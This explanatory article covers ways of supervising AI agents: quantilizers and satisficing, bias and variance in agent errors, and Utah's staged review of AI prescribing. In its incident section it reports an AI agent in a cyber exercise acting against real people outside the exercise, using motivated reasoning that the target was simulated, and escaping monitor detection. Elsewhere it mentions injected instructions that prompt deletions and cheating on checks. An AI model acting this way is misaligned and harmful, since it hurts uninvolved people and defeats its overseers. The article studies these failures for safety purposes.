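*The Agent Incident Registry (2026)*, which has collected 487 cases, attributes agent failures to a model's behavior combined with its credentials, tools and authority. This explanation fits these cases better than Amazon's does. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that does not show that a person would have chosen to.

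Permissions also can't replace supervision when the job itself requires a dangerous action. The vendors' recommended settings stopped agents from deleting whole tables in most of the database systems, but usually still let them delete rows, since applications need to do that. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the restrictions left losses of original data almost unchanged. Between a third and a little over half of those losses came from deletions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in the data. Similarly, a hotel's agent needs permission to cancel bookings, but that permission also lets it cancel the wrong guest's booking. The hotel could let it cancel a few bookings an hour on its own and require an employee's approval for more.

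## Would an agent that settles for good enough be safer?

Permissions and approvals limit what an agent can do. Another way to avoid extreme actions is to limit how hard the agent searches for the best result.

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for a search that stops at the first option that is good enough. For example, someone selling a house may set a minimum price and accept the first offer above it instead of waiting for the highest possible offer. Simon used the concept to explain how people decide when they lack information or when finding the best option would take too much calculation.

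AI safety researchers are interested for a different reason. An agent that maximizes a score will take whichever action scores highest, even one its designers would have rejected had they thought of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A minimum standard doesn't fix this by itself, because it rules out poor results but doesn't determine how the agent chooses among acceptable ones. If a firm asks an agent to free 100 gigabytes of disk space, the agent can meet the standard by deleting the backups. An agent that tries to be as sure as possible of reaching a modest target may also take extreme precautions. It could even hand the job to a maximizer, which would very probably reach the target.

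### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for making that choice in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions that a trusted source would produce. The source could be a careful employee, or a model that imitates one. The method has four steps:

1. List the actions the source might take and how likely it is to take each one.
2. Rank them by expected score.
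3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the source's probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the source's probabilities.

Suppose a firm wants to cut its storage bill and scores plans by the money they save. An employee is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, and the plan that saves the most deletes the backups. The employee would propose it 0.1% of the time, while a maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q set to 10% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it deletes the backups 1% of the time. With q set to 1%, it picks from the best ten and deletes them 10% of the time.

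The general guarantee is that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's. Let γ(a) be the probability that the source takes action a, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm the action does. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction q with probability γ(a)/q and never takes the others, so its expected harm is the sum of γ(a)c(a)/q over the top fraction. Adding the remaining actions cannot lower that sum, because c(a) is never negative, and the sum over all actions is the source's expected harm divided by q.

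If the source does harm once in a million actions and q is one in a thousand, the quantilizer does harm at most once in a thousand actions.

This is a worst case, which occurs only if every harmful action scores high enough to be in the top fraction. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer does harm exactly as often as the source. Cheating on a check comes close to the worst case, because a successful cheat usually gets a high score.

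The guarantee is attractive because it covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to write down. In the storage example, nobody had to tell the quantilizer that backups matter. The quantilizer would also hand its work to a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the source would. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

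### Picking the best of several tries

A more familiar method is to draw n proposals from the source and carry out the one with the highest score. The chosen proposal cannot do more harm than all n would have done together, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single proposal drawn from the source. Picking the best of 1,000 proposals therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q set to one in a thousand.

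The table compares the two methods when the quality of the source's proposals is normally distributed and the score measures quality exactly. Quality is given in standard deviations above the source's average.

| Limit on harm, relative to the source | Quantilizer | Best of n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (q = 10%, n = 10) | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 times (q = 1%, n = 100) | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 times (q = 0.1%, n = 1,000) | 3.37 | 3.24 |
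| 10,000 times (q = 0.01%, n = 10,000) | 3.96 | 3.85 |

Searching harder for better results weakens a safety guarantee by an exact amount. Each tenfold increase in searching raises the limit on harm tenfold but improves the result by less than the previous tenfold increase did.

The limit for the best of n assumes that the agent compares proposals before it carries one out. If it carries out all n, the expected harm is n times that of a single try, whichever result the firm keeps. Agent B in the opening example had this problem when its failed tries did damage.

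Simon's rule is also a quantilizer, provided that the options come from a trusted source. Suppose an agent draws proposals until one meets a fixed standard, and a fraction q of all proposals would meet it. Each acceptable proposal is then 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw from the source, so a stricter standard raises the limit on harm. If half of the proposals are good enough, settling for the first acceptable one can at most double the harm. If only one in a thousand is good enough, the limit is 1,000 times the source's harm, the same as for picking the best of 1,000.

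### Objections to quantilizers

The guarantee is only useful if the source is already very safe. If the source does harm once in 1,000 actions and q is 1 in 1,000, the limit on the probability of harm is 100%. The limit is also 100% when only harmful actions get a high score, because every action in the top fraction is then harmful. Confirming that a source is safe enough would also require observing a great many harmless actions, as it would for an agent that might delete a database.

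One reply is that firms already rely on sources they haven't tested so thoroughly, their employees. *When to use quantilization* makes a related assumption, that people who write a scoring rule may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption is fairly reasonable when an agent imitates people doing the same job. It is much less reasonable when the source is a model that developers have already trained hard to get high scores, since that training may have made the harmful shortcuts common.

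*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests choosing the fraction q according to one's tolerance for risk, and describes the chance of an extreme action as minuscule. That is true only if the source's rate of harm is small compared with q, so choosing q sensibly requires a decent estimate of that rate.

Repeated use is a more serious problem for agents. Suppose damage requires three bad choices in a row, and the source makes each one 1% of the time. The source then causes the damage once in a million tries. A quantilizer with q at 10% may make each bad choice up to 10% of the time, so it could cause the damage once in 1,000 tries. The risk could be 1,000 times higher because the factor of 10 applies at each of the three steps.

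A designer can avoid this by applying the method once, to a complete plan, but then the agent can't be very selective at any single step. To keep the overall factor at 10 over 100 steps, a quantilizer that works step by step could discard only the worst 2.3% of the source's actions each time, so it would behave almost exactly like the source.

Quantilizers also get worse results, and the loss is large when success is rare. The bound on harm also applies to success, so a quantilizer can reach a rare success at most 1/q times as often as the source does. If an employee would find a certain proof once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q at one in a thousand would find it at most once in a thousand tries. Accepting this loss is pointless for proofs, where failed tries are harmless. It makes more sense for an agent that manages live databases, where an ordinary good result is enough.

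Supervision can recover some of the loss. If a reviewer stops 95% of harmful proposals before the agent acts, the agent can search 20 times as many proposals under the same limit on harm. This assumes the reviewer also stops 95% of the highest-scoring harmful proposals, which may be the most persuasive.

Later designs replace the ranking with a target. Suppose an investment agent's target is 5% a year, and it has a cautious plan that earns 2% on average and an aggressive one that earns 12%. If it chooses the aggressive plan 30% of the time, it earns 5% on average and has no reason to look for a plan that earns 20%. But it still takes the aggressive plan fairly often, so the designer would also have to limit how widely the results vary. A target removes the pressure towards extremes, but it doesn't limit harm unless the plans come from a trusted source.

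*Explained simply quantilizers* calls quantilizers "just theoretical right now", but repeated sampling is common. The arithmetic is still useful to anyone who samples repeatedly, because it shows how much safer each proposal has to be when an agent picks from more of them.

### Erratic and systematic failure

The guarantee works best when harmful actions are rare accidents. If an agent regularly does the wrong thing because it is pursuing the wrong aim, there is no safe source of actions to draw from. Researchers separate the two cases by splitting an agent's error into bias and variance.

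Suppose an agent should refund a customer $100. One version always refunds $90, and another refunds $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first version's error is all bias, the squared distance between the average answer and the correct one. The second version's average refund is exactly right, so its error is all variance, the spread of the answers around their own average.

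*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to examine how more capable models will fail. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a share of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Across many tasks, the variance share is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of (1 − p), which equals the chance that a second independent try at a task will succeed after the first has failed.

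If GPT-5 had even odds on the tasks with mixed results, variance accounted for about 17% of its error on METR's two-hour tasks, and the rest was systematic. For Kimi-K3, the share due to variance was about 37%, based on its E-Bench scores.

### What the "hot mess" experiments found

The paper is named after an earlier theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. To test this theory on AI, Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

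The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning often indicates a hard question, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent. This makes the finding fairly convincing for the models they tested, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the inconsistency.

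Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right aim faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

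The researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers at a time on the science questions. As theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how much of a model's error is variance. The table shows how much of an initial error of 100 remains after averaging.

| Variance share of the error | 1 answer | Average of 4 | Average of 32 |
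|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 62.5 | 51.6 |
| 20% | 100 | 85 | 80.6 |

An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this remedy directly, because it can't average actions such as deletions the way it can average price estimates. Hägele and colleagues note that the agent typically can't reset the world between attempts either.

The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes well beyond their experiments, which tested models from 2025 on tasks with clear right answers. The researchers also believed that the models' training goals matched what people wanted in those tasks. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve if the training goal is badly specified. The experiments therefore leave out the situation in which a systematic failure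 is most likely.

### The critics of "hot mess"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that variance's share of the error doesn't measure the size of the error. This is right, as the pass/fail formula shows. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success on each task has a variance share of 99.9%, while one with a 0.1% chance has a share of 0.1%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A model's variance share may rise simply because the model has become better at its tasks.

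However, the formula doesn't account for the finding about length. If nothing else changed, harder questions would tend to lower the variance share, but the share rose on questions that needed longer reasoning.

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* also objects that the paper assumes that models don't hide their real aims. In the discussion of that critique, the research team replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome that people did not want. That is true in principle, but a test would detect the bias only if it gave the model a reason to act on its hidden aim, and a multiple-choice question about chemistry probably doesn't.

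On model size, the team replied that two of its three kinds of evidence link greater intelligence with errors that are less consistent. Those two are a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, humans, animals and organizations, and the imitation experiment with small models. The third, from ordinary language models, is the mixed Qwen3 result, so the critic seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

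The team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of its writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. It revised its blog post to clarify that the measure covers only how consistent errors are across repeated attempts.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the same results, so the experiments can't settle whether the hot mess paper's conclusion is right. Even if that critique is too harsh, the share of past errors that were erratic is weak evidence about which failures will do the most harm.

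### A harmful failure that recurred

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, saw a serious and much more systematic failure while testing Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people who had nothing to do with it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

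Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. The harmful conduct recurred however much evidence they added. An explicit instruction not to go ahead made it much rarer but did not eliminate it. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that the action would harm a real person.

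Järviniemi and colleagues also checked the model's reasoning for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect the cause was training that favored completing tasks, but their evidence for this cause is indirect.

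Chance still seems to have played a part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of the original runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a chosen point, the conduct recurred in most replays. The figures count different things, but they suggest that an agent may begin harmful conduct partly by chance and then continue it quite consistently. If so, retrying from one step back would mostly repeat the failure, while starting over might avoid it.

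The replays don't show how common systematic failures are in ordinary work, because the researchers chose this run for its seriousness and the exercise itself involved attacking computer systems. Several other models behaved similarly in a wider set of simulated exercises, though most did so far less often than Mythos 5. Newer Anthropic models did better, but they were also more likely to recognize a test of their conduct, so their real improvement may be smaller.

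This evidence is compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI*. Most of a model's errors on ordinary questions can be erratic while its most harmful errors are systematic, especially if training rewarded it for finishing tasks even when that meant ignoring limits.

### Repeating and voting

Running an agent again is a good way to catch errors that vary from run to run. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its results wrong, and a firm runs every task twice and sends any disagreement to a person. If the errors are independent, both runs will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If the agent always fails on the same 5% of tasks and in the same way, both runs will give the same wrong result on those tasks and the person will never see the failures.

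Voting can make a systematic failure worse. Taking the majority of five independent runs lowers a 20% chance of doing the wrong thing to about 6%, but it raises an 80% chance to 94%, which makes the agent more reliable in the ordinary sense and also more harmful.

Supervisors can at least reproduce systematic failures. If an agent always cancels the wrong booking when a customer has two accounts, a few replays will confirm the problem, and the firm can then send such customers to an employee.

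Systematic failures can also affect many users at once. If 1,000 firms each run the same agent once a day and it fails at random in 0.1% of runs, about one firm a day has a problem. If it instead fails only when a widely used website changes its layout, which happens one day in 1,000, the average failure rate is the same, but all 1,000 firms have the problem on the same day. Their support staff and backups might cope with one failure a day but not with 1,000 at once.

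A second model that reads the agent's explanations may not catch a systematic failure either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident with Mythos 5, which concluded that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the conduct because the model's invalid reasoning appeared to justify it. But Kumari reports that Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged what the agent did in the July exercise.

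To catch this kind of failure, a supervisor needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a record of the outside systems it contacted. It also helps to have limits that hold even when the agent has concluded that they don't apply. The institute no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

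## Prescribing in Utah: loosening supervision in stages

An operator can supervise a new agent closely at first and loosen supervision as evidence of its reliability builds up. Utah is trying this with AI systems that prescribe medicine. Its agreements with the companies set out how many cases physicians must review before they may check less, so we can calculate how much evidence supports each step.

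### The acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by an AI system. Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The system then scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

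Utah normally allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the limits on Nolla's system, which the state calls hard stops. The system may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug often sold as Accutane. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

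| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| All later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a reported side effect |

The state's rule makes the final sample monthly, although some early coverage, such as KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, described it as weekly. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval, according to The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The state can also reverse the process. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

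### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, covers renewals of about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The system can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and it can't change doses or renew controlled substances. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review every renewal after it is issued for the next 1,000, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

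Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when every renewal still needed a physician's approval. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 renewals and passed the other 280 to a physician. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest, around 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and agreed with the system on about 43. The more flattering figure of 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician supported.

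The second opinion could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. Suppose the second physician had reviewed all the recommendations and, like the first, objected to 9%. Since both objected to about 3%, at least one would have objected to about 15%, leaving about 85% that both supported. The state could therefore score the same system at about 85% if it required both physicians' approval, 91% if it counted only the first's, or 97% if it accepted either's. Only the last would meet the 95% that Nolla needs.

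A disagreement is not always an error by the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. The disagreements seem to have been fairly harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report, states that the most serious ones carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But Doctronic supplied the analysis, and its own physicians did the reviews. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

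### What a clean record can show

If physicians review n prescriptions from a system with error rate e, the chance that they see no error is (1 − e)^n. If they see none, the highest error rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Prescriptions reviewed without an error | Error rate that remains possible |
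|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Nolla's first 100 patients can therefore show that the system isn't badly wrong, but a clean record would still be compatible with an error rate of about one in 33 prescriptions. If the record is still clean at the 500th patient, that rate falls to about one in 170.

Requiring 95% agreement is much looser than requiring a clean record. If physicians disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. A system with a true rate of 10% would pass the test about 6% of the time, and a system with a true rate of 5%, which exactly meets the standard, would fail it about 38% of the time.

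Hard stops are even more difficult to test on live patients, because only patients who should trigger one provide evidence. If ten of the first 100 people should be turned away and the system catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such people. The state has a better option than waiting for more cases, because a company can test fixed rules on thousands of invented patients before anyone uses the app. Such testing doesn't help when a real patient gives a wrong answer, for example because she doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

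Nolla tested its system in advance. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, cites more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in the company's internal tests. These tests make up for the small number of live patients only if the test photos and answers resemble what patients send from home.

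### After most of the checking stops

Once physicians review only a sample, the chance that m sampled prescriptions include at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^m, where e is the error rate per prescription. If Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month, a physician reviews 50.

| Error rate | Chance of seeing an error in one month | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 99.8% |
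| 0.1% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 6% |

Checking a sample works well for noticing that the system has become much worse, but poorly for finding uncommon errors. Each faulty prescription has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, so on average the system will have issued ten of them by the time a physician sees one. At Doctronic's minimum of 5%, it will have issued 20. With more patients, a physician would see the first one sooner, but the system would still have issued the same number on average.

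Rare severe harm is very hard to detect at this scale. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 will be injured. As with rare database deletions, ruling out a rate that high takes about 30,000 clean cases. If the state relied on the 10% sample alone, reaching that number would take 300,000 prescriptions, or three for each of the 100,000 Utahns who Nolla estimates have active acne. Reports of side effects help a great deal because they can come from any patient, not only those in the sample. But patients may not report a harm they don't connect with the treatment.

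The state also has a rule that it should be less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The most likely side effects of Nolla's creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using them. Doctronic's list includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots. A mistaken renewal or an interruption could be far more serious, so the same number of clean cases is less reassuring for Doctronic than for Nolla. The state has since removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list.

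### Reviewers who miss errors

These figures assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch only a share c, the highest error rate compatible with n clean reviews rises to roughly 3/(cn). If physicians catch half of the errors, the error rate could still be as high as 6% after 100 clean reviews and 1.2% after 500. If they did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, it could be about 22% after 100 clean reviews. Physicians reviewing prescriptions in their own field should do far better, though their attention may fade after hundreds of correct prescriptions.

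In a letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) warns that clinicians may trust the software's recommendations too much. Nolla's rule of two physicians is a sensible response, but it helps less when the same blurred photo misleads both.

A state could measure c directly by slipping some prescriptions with known errors into the reviews. It could also ask physicians to choose a treatment before they see the system's choice. Either method would show whether 95% agreement means the system is right or that the reviewers tend to go along with it.

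### A changed model or different patients

A clean record applies only to the version that physicians reviewed and the patients it treated. Companies often change their software, and Doctronic promises in its proposal to feed clinical outcomes back into training. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found 31% of its referrals too cautious.

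That would help patients who now wait for an appointment they don't need, which happens in about 87 of every 1,000 requests. But the 91% agreement rate applies only to renewals that the more cautious version chose to recommend. Physicians agreed with 69% of its referrals. If the tuned version instead approved a quarter of those referred cases, chosen at random, the share of approved renewals that a physician would question would rise from 9% to about 14%. Careful tuning should do better, but only new reviews can show whether it has. If physicians checked 50 cases from the tuned version and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 6% based on those cases alone.

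New patients raise the same difficulty. Fadul hopes that Nolla will eventually treat people from the age of 13, but a record built on adults is weak evidence of how well the system works for teenagers. Even if the eligibility rules stay the same, early users of an AI service may differ from later ones. It would be reasonable to repeat the full review for a new age group or a substantial change in the model, and to use a shorter one for small updates.

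### Why the agent is narrow

Staged supervision works best for an agent that does one thing adequately. Nolla's cases resemble each other, so a correct decision about one patient is some evidence about the next. If an agent does a wider range of work, the same number of reviews has to cover more kinds of mistakes.

Under Doctronic's original agreement, the first 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug. Suppose the drugs fell into 20 equally common groups, and the system was wrong 20% of the time in one group and never in the others. Overall, it would be right 99% of the time and would easily pass a 95% test. The state later changed the rule, and each medication group now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions. In this example, that would mean 5,000 reviews instead of 250, but the faulty group would produce about 50 errors, which reviewers could hardly overlook.

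A more capable system might recognize unusual skin diseases, combine treatments in ways most doctors wouldn't consider, and prescribe from the whole range of drugs. Its best decisions could be much better than anything Nolla's system can offer. But they would also be the hardest to evaluate, because few similar cases would exist and physicians might disagree with a choice that was right. A test that measures agreement with physicians would penalize that choice just as it would a wrong one.

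The drawback of this caution is that people with severe acne, who have the most to gain from quick treatment, still have to see a clinician, and patients who need pills can't get them from the AI. For these patients, it would probably be better for a more capable system to make suggestions and a physician to approve each one indefinitely. They would benefit from the system's best ideas without depending on its reliability, but they would still have to wait for a physician.

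### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly argue that AI prescribing improves access to care. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist. Its app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Fadul would rather have dermatologists spend their time on melanoma than on basic acne. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that people not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if those figures are right, they don't show how many deaths an online renewal service would prevent. After about three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

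Supporters also object to comparing AI with ideal care. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise considers what information prescribers usually have when they renew, in discussing whether the system should need a patient's health record. Usual practice is the right comparison, but it requires data on how often physicians make mistakes with the same requests. Oskowitz's claim that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, is not supported by such data. The company's main study compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them, but the cases were not renewals, and a match can't show that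 either side was safer.

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) called the first renewal results very reasonable. Physicians' organizations have been much more critical. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned about only after the agreement was in place. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That was a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but not to the board's concern about the system authorizing renewals by itself.

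The American College of Physicians opposes that later step, autonomous renewals, until independent studies cover representative patients and count missed problems as well as matching decisions. It argues that agreement rates alone can't establish safety, and the calculations above support that argument. Its demand for studies is harder to meet for rare harms, because no study of a few hundred patients could rule them out. Applied strictly, the demand would keep physicians approving every renewal for a very long time. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, accepts that AI can help but doubts that it can meet the standards for practicing alone.

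Other critics object to how Utah makes its decisions. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) complains that companies define their own benchmarks and deploy first. He proposes national licensing for medical AI, with tests of competence before it treats anyone. Utah replies that regulators must approve every benchmark. Its staged reviews also resemble the supervised training of a young doctor, except that medical students must meet common standards before that training begins. In KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Bressman and other experts say they don't oppose AI prescribing itself.

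A commentary summarized in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the lack of a planned independent evaluation and Doctronic's attempt to disclaim liability. The state has since brought in outside evaluators and barred companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. It also involved the licensing board before approving Nolla, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The commentary also warned that patients who renew online will miss the visit at which a doctor might have noticed something else, and that concern remains.

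### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

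Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Nolla's first 100 patients in Utah have a similar protection, but it is temporary.

Utah's approach is somewhat at odds with Article 14, under which more autonomy is a reason for stronger oversight. Utah reduces physicians' review just when the system begins to act alone. Utah would answer that the earlier stages have shown the risk to be low, which is fairly persuasive for acne creams but much less so for drugs that can cause rare, severe harm. Article 14 sets no number of cases that would be enough to show this, so a company using Utah's stages in Europe would have to justify each reduction in review based on the remaining risk.

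No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval. A prescribing system would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply.
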